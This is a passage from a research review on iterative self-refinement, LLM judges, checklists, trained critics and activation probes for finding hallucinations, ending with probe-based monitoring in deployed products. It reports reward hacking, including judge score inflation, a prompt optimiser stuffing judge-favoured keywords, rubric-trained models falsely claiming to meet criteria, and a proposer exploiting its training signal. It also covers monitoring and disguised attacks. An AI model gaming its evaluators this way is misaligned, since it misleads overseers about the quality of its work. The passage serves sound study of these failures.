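In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge's scores keep tracking human opinion over repeated revisions. They had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revise 23 human-written college application essays five times each. The same model, under different instructions, acted as judge, scoring every draft from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggesting improvements. Three people with a humanities background graded each essay against the same rubric, without seeing the other drafts.

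With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without seeing the conversation. Those scores stayed close to the human ratings, so the inflation came from the loop.

Sharing the conversation history made the problem worse. When the writer and judge could both see one earlier round, the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings, and the gap grew when both could see three. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant, but a sample of 23 essays per setting could have missed a real one. Pan and colleagues suspect that a writer and judge built on the same model misread the rubric in the same way, so the writer makes changes that the judge wrongly rewards.

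The rubric scored grammar and punctuation, development of ideas, vividness of detail, and style separately. With GPT-3.5, only grammar and punctuation, the criterion closest to a checkable rule, kept improving according to both the judge and the human graders. On the other three, the human graders' scores stopped rising after one round or fell. GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and the human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds.

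Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found the same kind of inflation in translation, where a reference gives a firmer measure of quality. They defined self-bias as

bias = average of (the model's score for its own output − the true score).

Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, then repeatedly criticised and revised their translations. Each translation started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major error, down to a minimum of −25. The system kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The researchers estimated the true score with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation.

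Over ten rounds, GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations increasingly high scores, while the reference-based score did not improve. One graduate student also graded a sample of the Yoruba translations. Measured against the student's scores, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6.

One Yoruba sentence described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 first translated it as four rats that had developed diabetes. After two revisions, the translation read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4's own score for the translation had risen from −11 to a perfect 0, but the human score was still −11.

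Revision did improve the translations' scores on an automatic measure of fluency and ease of understanding. A reader who doesn't know Yoruba might therefore prefer the later translations, even though they were no more faithful to the source.

Part of the growing bias probably comes from selection. A system that keeps only higher-scoring drafts tends to keep those the judge overrates, even if the judge has no preference for its own work. The researchers' test of selection fits this explanation: when Llama 2 7B chose the best of its own translations, its bias was 20.9 points with 32 candidates, compared with 8.8 with only one.

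GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini did improve steadily on the reference-based measure when they received accurate feedback. A separate model compared each translation with the reference and reported the location, type and severity of its errors, but not how to fix them. The models could already write better translations but had not known what was wrong with their own. However, this feedback needs a reference translation, which a translator does not have when translating a new text.

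Repeated rewriting can also move an answer away from the question, which researchers call semantic drift. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* compared free-form and multiple-choice versions of the same questions about ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions. Six small and mid-sized models revised their answers up to five times. Free-form answers improved in the first one or two rounds, then levelled off or got worse. On multiple-choice questions, the models seldom changed their answers, whether right or wrong.

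The paper attributes the later losses to drift based on the number of right answers that became wrong, but it did not measure changes in meaning. The answers were also short and had references to grade them against. The result shows a risk of free wording but may not hold for qualities such as style.

### Whether judges favour their own writing

How much it helps to use a different model as judge depends on why a model's scores for its own answers are inflated. A model may rate its own answers highly because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the model's scores with independent "gold" judgements. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) also considered whether a model that answered a question badly may be unable to recognise a bad answer to it, whoever wrote it.

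They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and recorded the probability that the judge voted for it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the rival. Self-preference is the difference between the two probabilities:

Δ = P(vote for its own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer).

After this correction, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies. On general instructions, for example, Qwen2.5 7B's figure fell from 37.6% to 4.9%. Gemma 2 9B's fell from 43.5% to 22.9%, so some models still seem to favour their own work.

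The correction removed about 99% of the apparent bias on one set of mathematics problems, but only about 79% on the general instructions. Self-preference may therefore be stronger on tasks where taste matters more. The evidence for the general instructions is weaker, though, because other language models decided which answer was worse.

Telling a judge who wrote a text can bias its scores even if it has no preference for its own style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges were not told who had made the choices they were scoring. Judges scored a choice higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. A refinement system should therefore hide a draft's authorship from its judge.

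A judge may share the writer's preferences even if it is a different model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, and that they favour models from their own family even when grading against a rubric. Pan and colleagues did not test a different model as judge, but their results support using a judge that has not seen the conversation.

Even that judge becomes less reliable once a system starts optimising for its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that was improving another model's prompt and found that the judge favoured certain keywords. The program changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those keywords, which raised the scores without adding anything new to the explanations.

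### Dividing quality into a checklist

A checklist replaces one overall judgement with many narrow ones. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten yes/no items on average. The problems include essay questions from Korean universities and the California bar exam, but about a third are mathematics. Some institutions supplied their own marking criteria, but for most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers edited it. Experts with doctorates approved 96.1% of a sample of 854 checklist items.

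GPT-4.1 marked each item, and a response passed only if it satisfied all of them. Even a response with an independent 90% chance of satisfying each of ten items would pass only 35% of the time. The researchers tested 34 models, either leaving them to find their own faults or telling them which items they had failed. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed.

| Model | First answer | After up to four unaided revisions | After up to four revisions with failed items listed |
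|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

Unaided revision changed each model's pass rate by −2.5 to +2.6 percentage points. Law was a partial exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Giving the model a list of failed items is a form of oracle-guided refinement, because the list comes from the same checklist that determines the final score. Claude's 98.4% shows that it could add almost anything listed as missing, but not that people would find the resulting essays well written.

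Responses can also get worse with little change in the pass rate. In DeepSeek-R1's second unaided revision, 19.1% of judgements went from right to wrong and 8.1% from wrong to right. These must be judgements of individual checklist items, since about 44% were right beforehand and under 9% of whole responses passed. On that reading, the revision broke 43% of the items the model had satisfied and fixed 14% of those it had missed. The pass rate barely moved, so most of the broken items must have been in responses that were already failing.

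In another experiment, the models received the whole checklist but not the judge's verdicts on their drafts, so they had to work out what they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the checklist, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, compared with 4.6%. The criteria alone were therefore enough for much of the improvement.

This is promising for open-ended work, because a person can often say what a report should cover without having a reference report. But a checklist written from a reference answer may give away some of that answer. A fair test would give the model the same list before its first draft. In the word-list experiment by Huang, Chen and colleagues, stating the full requirement at the start worked better than refinement.

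When Lee and colleagues gave feedback on only half of the checklist, models fixed the problems mentioned in the feedback but struggled with the rest. A rubric can therefore improve the qualities someone has written down and leave the others mostly unchanged. This is a particular problem for taste, since people often recognise good prose without being able to list what makes it good.

Models can also learn to satisfy a rubric in appearance only. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models trained with rubric scores as the reward. During training, their answers increasingly claimed to meet the criteria, even when a requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. The scores fell after the researchers told the judge not to give credit for such claims alone, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as satisfied. Anyone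 can check whether a quoted passage appears in the answer, but deciding whether it explains anything well still takes judgement.

### Training critics on what the writer does with their advice

Like a checklist, a trained critic can supply a diagnosis, but it is hard to decide what to reward the critic for. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) first rewarded a critic for covering the points that human critics had made, and the critic learned to write far too many criticisms. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points, but longer training led the critic to repeat criticisms.

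*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) instead judges critiques by their effect on a particular writer model. The researchers first found that, on a writing benchmark, critiques from larger models scored higher for quality when judged on their own, but did not reliably lead the same writer to make better revisions. Larger writers also benefited more from the same critiques than smaller ones did.

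Their training method starts with a draft by the writer, Qwen3 8B. The critic, also based on Qwen3 8B, writes four critiques of the draft, and the writer revises the draft once for each. A larger model then reads the task, draft, critique and revision, and scores each critique from 1 to 10 based on whether it identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. Training raises the probability of the critiques that score above the average of the four. Because all four critiques address the same draft and go to the same writer, differences in score mostly reflect the advice.

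The researchers also measured how much of the improvement came from the content of the advice. They had the same writer revise the same drafts, which scored 72.33 on average, with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback given to the writer | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's advice on a different text | +0.55 |
| Advice from an untrained 120B model | +1.49 |
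| The trained critic's advice on this text | +2.78 |

A preference for the revised draft over the original doesn't show how much the critique helped, because revising without one also improves the draft. Revising with no critique produced about two thirds of the gain from revising with the untrained 120B model's critiques, and about a third of the gain with the trained critic's. Critiques meant for another text were worse than none, so the trained critic's success depended on what it said about the particular draft.

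Kim and colleagues then trained the writer to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts, which raised the average score of its first drafts to 75.96. Alternating between training the critic and the writer raised it to 76.72. The 8B writer gained 3.63 points with a critic trained for it and 2.75 points with one trained for the smaller Qwen3 4B.

A language model scored the critiques during training, so the critic could have learned to please that judge. Two checks make it less likely that this fully explains the gains. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the judge on the best of the four critiques for 89.5% of 200 sampled prompts. Three students also compared outputs for 50 writing prompts without knowing which system had produced them. By majority vote, they preferred the writer trained with the new critic to the original on 42 prompts and preferred the original on 3. They also preferred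 it to a writer trained with the 120B model's critiques on 35 prompts and preferred the other writer on 7. The human test was small, but score gains on open-ended writing need this kind of evidence.

### Removing toxic language

Unaided revision works more reliably when the instruction names one clear quality. In *An Explanation of Intrinsic Self-Correction via Linear Representations and Latent Concepts*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion parameters continue 500 sentences from a collection that tends to draw out toxic language, then asked it four times to make its answer non-toxic. An automatic service scored toxicity from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.138 to 0.078 after one revision and to 0.069 after four. When they asked for toxic text instead, the average rose from 0.130 to 0.322 after one revision and to 0.397 after four.

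They propose that a revision instruction shifts the model's activations along directions that correspond to concepts:

new activations = old activations + λ₁ℓ₁ + λ₂ℓ₂ + …

Each ℓ is a direction that separates words with some property from words without it, and each λ is the strength of the shift. A concept with a clear boundary, such as being an animal, should have a direction that separates words well. "Good" has no such boundary, so an instruction to make an essay good gives the model much less guidance. On this account, the instruction acts similarly to steering, but through words.

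The measurements only partly support the theory. In the first round, the instruction to be toxic shifted the activations strongly towards the 100 most toxic words and slightly away from the 100 least toxic. The instruction to be non-toxic shifted them away from both groups almost equally, although toxicity fell most in that round. In later rounds of the toxic condition, the activations shifted away from the most toxic words, even though the final texts were more toxic than the first revisions.

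Much of the improvement may be explained more simply by the revision prompt, which supplied a criterion missing from the initial prompt. The first answers in the two conditions were about equally toxic, which suggests that the initial prompt did not ask for either kind of text. The toxicity score also measures only one quality, so a dull or irrelevant continuation could still score well if it was polite.

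### Signals that need no judge

Some methods avoid judges during training by using the probabilities that models assign to text. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a model for writing text that a second model finds likely. For each token yₜ in an answer to prompt x, the reward is

rₜ = log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens),

where p is the second model's probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets −0.69 and one with a probability of 0.01 gets −4.6, so training favours answers that the second model would expect. This changes the writer's weights and involves no revision, although a system could in principle use the same score to choose among drafts.

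The researchers trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts alone, using a larger Gemma model for the probabilities. Two LLM judges then compared answers from before and after training. Counting each tie as half a win, the trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons.

A control that replaced the trained second model with one that had random weights still won 55.8% of comparisons for one Qwen model, so part of the gain did not come from the second model's knowledge. Every trained second model did better, winning between 59.2% and about 70%.

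Gorbett and Shirazi also say that their method matches direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. That is a generous reading of their results, since their model won 44.0% of direct comparisons with a DPO-trained one. The two were closer when each was compared with a third model, with win rates of 36.2% and 37.6%.

The reward measures how predictable a text is to the second model. Predictable text is often fluent and relevant, and common facts are usually more likely than common errors. But the reward also favours the second model's style, its stock phrases and any falsehoods it has learned. It would penalise an original image or a surprising true fact, so it could be a poor measure of quality where originality matters. The researchers acknowledge the risk that outputs will drift towards the second model's style. They did not see this in their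 experiments, but they did not test long training runs.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use no second opinion at all. One model, the Proposer, invents questions and hints, and another, the Generator, answers each question with and without the hint. The training signal is

δ = average over tokens of [log p(token | question) − log p(token | question, hint)],

measured on the answer written without the hint. A large δ means that the hint made the Generator's original answer seem much less likely to it. The Proposer learns to find questions and hints with a large δ, and the Generator learns to prefer its answers with hints to those without.

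However, a hint could produce a large δ without improving the answer, for example if it is misleading or only asks for a different style. The researchers had to add penalties for long hints and repeated questions to stop the Proposer from exploiting the signal. They trained the Generator only on the half of the pairs with smaller δ, partly because very large shifts could make training unstable. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that answers with hints are usually better, which δ does not measure.

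The reported gains reach 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge to score responses to general instructions, and 5.21 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. The mathematics result is stronger evidence that the model learned more than a style that LLM judges score highly, because its answers are checked against a key. But the test has only 30 problems, so 5.21 points is one or two more correct answers.

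## A complete system for long factual writing: probes that find, correct and reward

A long factual explanation has no single reference answer, but a reader can look up most of the names, dates and citations in it. Researchers can therefore label these texts claim by claim, train a probe on the labels, and apply it to unchecked texts. One group built a detector of false details this way. Another used similar probes to revise texts and train the model that wrote them.

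### Finding invented details

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect hallucinations (plausible but false statements). They focused on entities, such as people, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity occupies a specific span of tokens, so a probe can score it while the model is still writing.

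To get labels, the researchers asked five models thousands of questions on subjects such as medicine, law and the lives of well-known people, and told them to answer with as many specific details as possible. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in the answers, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations, so the training data mislabels any true detail that Claude could not confirm online.

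The labels were noisy in other ways too. A person who independently looked up 50 of the entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details the researchers had left unchanged. Real hallucinations are probably harder to check than errors planted in Wikipedia text.

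The simplest probe applies logistic regression to each token's activations at a layer near the end of the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may lie in only part of the phrase, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". A stronger version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights, but these can change what the model writes.

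The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples ten continuations or answers and measures how much they differ in meaning.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, a source not used in training | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
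| Mathematics solutions, not used in training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The trivia results probably overstate the probe's ability to tell true from false, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly all five times or never. The probe may partly have measured how difficult the questions were. The same could be true of the mathematics test, where each solution received a single score. The results for long answers are more informative because true and false details appear in the same text.

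The best probe found 72% of the hallucinated entities in long factual answers when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. In a text with 50 supported entities and 15 hallucinated ones, it would catch about 11 of the hallucinated entities, miss about 4, and wrongly flag about 5 supported ones.

Asking the models directly worked much worse. When Obeso and colleagues pointed to a sentence in a model's long answer and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for short trivia answers. Training the models to answer this question barely helped. Labels on short answers were also a poor substitute for labels on long ones. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than those trained on long answers.

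On its own, a detector can only signal when a system should stop. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Having it abstain whenever a token's score passed a threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. A system that revises doubtful claims might keep more of the correct answers.

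### Four probes around one model

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Gemma 3 12B, built at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The researchers took their prompts from Obeso and colleagues' question set. Their method has four steps, each with its own probe or prompt.

The system first divides the text into claims. A small transformer reads Gemma's activations and predicts, for each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before it. Another probe then reads the activations across each claim and estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the probability reaches 0.7, the system flags the claim.

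Gemma receives the flagged claim in a separate prompt, which describes the text as a student's work and the claim as one a grader has questioned. It chooses to maintain, correct or retract the claim, then writes a short continuation that does so. In one case, the text cited a 1984 book by Leslie Valiant called *Machine learning*. Gemma wrote that no such book was known and that Valiant had published the work in research papers.

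Finally, a probe scores the response. Corrections and retractions have separate probes because a good retraction only has to withdraw the specific detail that is wrong, while a good correction must also supply a true replacement.

The researchers trained all four probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model. Gemini extracted about 5 million claims from 76,849 texts by Gemma and checked each one twice with web search. If the two verdicts differed, the researchers relabelled the claim as lacking enough information. The average text had about 65 claims, 15 of which Gemini judged false.

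The researchers then prompted the untrained Gemma to respond to each of the 1.14 million false claims. It maintained 39.5% of them, tried to correct 47.7% and retracted 12.8%. Gemini graded 14.7% of the attempted corrections as successful, compared with 69.4% of the retractions. Gemma therefore replaced a false claim with a true one only about 7% of the time, even though the prompt specified which claim was in doubt. The researchers trained the two scoring probes on the graded responses.

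### Training on the probes' scores

During reinforcement learning, Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. Training then worked much as it does for mathematical answers, except that the reward came mainly from a probe's estimate of whether the response had resolved the error.

The probes supplied only part of the reward. The original Gemma also judged from the text whether each response was readable and specific and did what it was supposed to do. An unreadable response earned −0.2, and a vague one earned 0. A response that passed these checks earned the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.

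Retracting is easier than correcting, so a model rewarded equally for both might learn to withdraw everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for retractions by 0.65, after subtracting a penalty λ that they updated during training:

λ_new = λ + 0.2(r − 0.4),

where r is the current share of retractions. The penalty rises whenever retractions exceed 40% of the total. The danger was real: after 60 training steps, the model was successfully retracting about 50% of the false claims that the system caught and correcting fewer than 3%. After 360 steps, it was retracting 36% and correcting 17%.

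The probes scored each response from the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training could raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. This matters because training directly through a probe's score can make the probe a much worse detector, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports.

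### Where the 58% reduction came from

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 new prompts. For this result, Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim. The system identified the most common action among them, inserted the highest-scoring response with that action into the text, and let Gemma continue writing from there.

The averages in the researchers' results show how the number of false claims per text fell.

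| What the count includes | False claims per text | Share of the total reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma, with nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained Gemma, with responses inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| The same texts, after crediting successful responses | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the first 10 points of the gain remain when the trained model runs without probes. They are a side effect, because training rewarded Gemma's responses to flagged claims and never its first drafts.

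The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting the responses while Gemma was still writing. A sentence that begins "actually, let me check that" seems to make the rest of the text more accurate. It may keep later claims from building on the earlier mistake, or it may make Gemma more cautious in general. Gemma did make slightly fewer claims, 59 per text instead of 64, but the share that were false also fell, from about 28% to 16%.

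The responses directly account for the last 13 points. On average, they resolved 3.1 false claims per text and altered 0.9 true ones, for a net gain of 2.2. The reader still sees each resolved false claim, followed by its correction or retraction.

Reinforcement learning added a good deal to this gain, but finding doubtful claims and interrupting the text produced more than half of it even without reinforcement learning. When the untrained Gemma wrote the responses and the system inserted them, hallucinations fell by about 31%. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* web page, which summarises the research, 24.9 points of that came from the effect on later text. Ordinary training on responses graded by Gemini reached a 39.4% reduction in a single run.

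Choosing among 32 responses added little once the model was trained. With a single response per claim, the reduction was still about 57%. Selection mattered much more for the untrained model, which resolved 17% of the false claims the system caught with one response and 34% when the probes chose among 256. When Gemma's own text ratings from 1 to 10 were used to choose among the same 256 responses, it resolved 22%. Prasad and colleagues describe the probes' advantage as nearly 15 percentage points, although the averages in their full results give about 13.

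In this setting, probes on Gemma's activations ranked the responses better than Gemma's written scores did. But the probes had been trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while Gemma rated the responses without such training.

### The cost of the reward

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 in processor time. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The $344,064 covers only the web search fee, at $35 per thousand requests for 32,768 responses per step, so the full cost would have been higher.

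The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling data to train the probes. Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice in batches of ten, using about a million requests, and graded about 660,000 responses. At the same search fee, this would cost roughly $58,000. With the $3,818 added, the total is still less than a fifth of the estimate for Gemini, but the saving is far smaller than a factor of 90. The labelling is a one-time expense, so the saving would grow if the researchers reused the probes in further training runs.

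### Missed errors and bad corrections

The system caught 56% of the false claims that the trained Gemma still wrote. Of those it caught, it replaced 22% with true claims, retracted 36% and did not resolve the other 42%. Overall, it corrected about 12 of every 100 false claims and retracted about 20.

The detection probe had performed better in development, with an AUROC of 0.94, when it received claims that Gemini had already marked out. In use, it worked from claims marked out by the other probe and from the activations of a model that training had changed.

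The results were worst for true claims that the system wrongly flagged. The untrained Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of these claims, depending on the run. After training, it altered or withdrew nearly all of them, because maintaining a claim never earned a reward. This leaves the detection probe as the only real protection for correct text.

That protection was fairly good at the chosen threshold, since about 85% of the flagged claims were false. The probe flagged 56% of the false claims (d = 0.56 in the earlier gate formula) and only about 2% of the others (f ≈ 0.02). A lower threshold would catch more errors but also spoil more true statements.

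Some corrections count as successes although they tell the reader little. In one text, Gemma illustrated severe blood loss with an invented car crash at a specific motorway exit on a specific date. The correction replaced the crash with a general statement about internal bleeding and dehydration, and Gemini graded the error as fixed. The new statement is true, but leaving out the example would have achieved the same result.

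In about 3% of texts, a bad response disrupted everything after it. One prompt was about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case. Gemma first successfully corrected its account of the case. Later it wrote that it had never heard of the case, and then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written.

The evaluation has a weakness because Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, with the same prompts and search tool. If Gemini consistently misjudges some type of claim, the probes will learn the mistake and Gemini will grade it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches, but they don't report an error rate.

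They also tested whether the training had harmed Gemma in other ways. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little; the largest drop was 2 points, on a test of general knowledge. Gemini chose the trained model's texts over the original's 50.9% of the time, but this comparison used texts with nothing inserted. The full system interrupts a text about six times, and the researchers did not test whether readers would want that.

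### What a model represents and what is true

Prasad and colleagues interpret the probes' scores as Gemma's beliefs, or its degree of uncertainty about a claim. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons why Gemma writes false claims that its own activations mark as doubtful. Gemma may not treat the task as strictly factual, since people also ask models to write fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded confident answers. Or the parts of the model that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that write it.

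All of these explanations assume that the activations contain a usable record of what the model takes to be true. The model can take false claims to be true and true claims to be false. If Gemma learned a common misconception from its training data, its activations may look the same as they do for a fact, leaving little for a probe to detect. This may explain some of the 44% of false claims that the system missed, though others may result from the threshold or from badly divided text.

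The examples also show the opposite mistake. Gemma invented a businessman and a company for its account of *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known case in American tax law. The system rightly flagged the claim, but the response said that the case itself did not seem to exist. In another text, Gemma gave the wrong conference for a paper on Soft Actor-Critic, a standard machine-learning algorithm, and then wrote that it did not recognise the algorithm. Gemini marked both retractions as incorrect, even though the probe had scored each one highest among the retractions available, so a high score did not guarantee a true response.

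Gemma may have had a weak memory of these subjects. A model can accurately report that it does not know a court case, but saying that the case does not exist is a claim about the world. A system that rewards retractions needs to distinguish between the two, because a reader who is told to doubt a real case is worse off.

A third possibility is that the probes, which were trained to predict Gemini's verdicts, partly rely on features of the activations that reflect neither belief nor truth. For example, if models usually invent citations with exact page numbers, a probe can do well by scoring all such citations as likely false. The tests by Obeso and colleagues fit this explanation to some extent. When a model read text written by another model, its probe's AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the reading model's own text. As with LiLaVe, most of the signal seems to be available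 without the activations of the model that wrote the text. It could come from general features of invented details, or from the reading model's own knowledge of the subject.

Detecting errors does seem to depend partly on the model's knowledge. Probes on larger models detected errors better, and all the probes did worse on text written by larger models, which may include true facts that a smaller model reading it has never learned. Facts that change after training pose a similar problem, especially as some models accept both the old and the new version.

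Prasad and colleagues propose sending claims with borderline probe scores to a verifier that uses more resources. This should help with those claims, but finding falsehoods that the model represents as true also requires looking up some claims the probe accepts.

The system shows fairly clearly that, when a text has no reference answer, activations can be used to locate many errors, choose among responses and provide a training reward. The researchers ran a large number of lookups once, and the activations let them apply the results to millions of new claims and responses with little extra computation. Activations could not provide facts that Gemma lacked, which is probably why the system withdrew more claims than it corrected.

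*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. A small frozen critic computes a score from signals in the model's attention mechanism, which draws information from earlier tokens, and this score contributes to the reward. In this task, too, a person can check the answer, by comparing it with the documents.

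### Quality that nobody can look up

Each claim used to train Gemma's probes was either true or false, even if Gemini sometimes misjudged it. For usefulness, originality and style, the labels are people's preferences. A probe could still learn to predict those preferences, and two recent studies tested how well this works.

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compared probes with ordinary prompted grading on three collections of summaries and stories that people had rated for quality. The probes judged pairs of texts, and one version used no ratings, only the main direction along which the activations varied. It agreed with the human raters significantly more than prompting did across four families of models, except with one very small model. Probes trained on human ratings did better still and also beat models that the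 researchers had fine-tuned as judges.

This suggests that a model's activations contain information about quality that its written grades do not fully reflect, much as Gemma's activations contained information about good corrections. But some of what makes a summary good can be checked, such as whether it agrees with the article, so results on summaries may be weak evidence about originality.

The evidence on general preferences is weaker. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested probes on a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. In about 61% of new pairs of replies, a linear probe picked the one a person had preferred. A more flexible probe did so in about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also corrects headline figures from its first version, which had suggested that a preference exists only in the comparison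 between two replies and is not a property of each.

A linear probe cannot settle that question. If h_A and h_B are the activations for the two replies, then

w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B.

Scoring the difference between the replies is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting. Training with a reward like the one Gemma received requires a separate score for each reply.

Disagreement among readers also limits how accurately any probe can predict preferences. If 65% of readers prefer reply A to reply B, a probe that always picks A will match a randomly chosen reader 65% of the time, and no probe can do better on that pair. A low score could therefore mean either that the activations contain little information or that readers disagree. By contrast, when people disagree about whether a date is false, a better search can show who is right.

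Both studies measured agreement on existing texts, so neither shows that a writer trained on the probe's score would produce better work. A score can be easy to raise without any benefit. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* identified internal features of a robot's control model that were associated with successful attempts, but choosing actions that scored much higher on those features did not make the robot succeed more often.

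In robotics, a failed attempt exposes the problem, and with factual writing a researcher can look up a sample of claims. The only way to check style is to ask more readers, ideally people whose ratings did not train the probe. LLM judges are cheaper, but they have known faults and may share the preferences the probe has learned. Originality may be the hardest quality to reward this way. A probe trained on texts that people once found original would have to recognise new work that differs from them. The more a writer optimises for the probe's score, the more the results may resemble the old examples.

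## Reliability and oversight: what is gained and lost by relying on internal signals

Internal signals appeal mainly because of their low cost, as they did when Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma. The table compares them with the other sources of feedback on cost and four factors that matter for oversight.

| Source | Cost per answer | Needs access to activations | Independence from the writer | Reason a person can read | How failure shows itself |
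|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth label | High, unless a reference answer already exists | No | High | Yes, the reference or source | Graders disagree, or a second look exposes the mistake |
| External tool | Usually low | No | High, unless the writer also wrote the tests | Yes, an error message | Crashes are obvious, missing tests are not |
| LLM judge | Moderate to high | No | Partial | Yes, but it may be wrong | A plausible critique with the wrong verdict |
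| Probe | Close to zero if the activations already exist | Yes | Low | No, only a score | A score that looks normal |

A model already computes its activations as it writes, so a probe that reads them adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) calculates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate checker takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports that probes used six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language models that performed about as well. By contrast, Anthropic reported in 2025 that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

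A company without access to its main model's activations can pass the text through a smaller open model and probe that one, as LiLaVe did with Phi's answers, but it then has to pay for the second model. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes such a system, which was 10 times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini as a judge and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1.

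### Probes in deployed products

Google DeepMind uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report the tests that informed this deployment. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Gemini models that read the same prompts and gave a verdict. The tests included long prompts, which were mostly computer code and ran up to about a million tokens. They also included disguised attacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced by rewriting harmful requests as stories.

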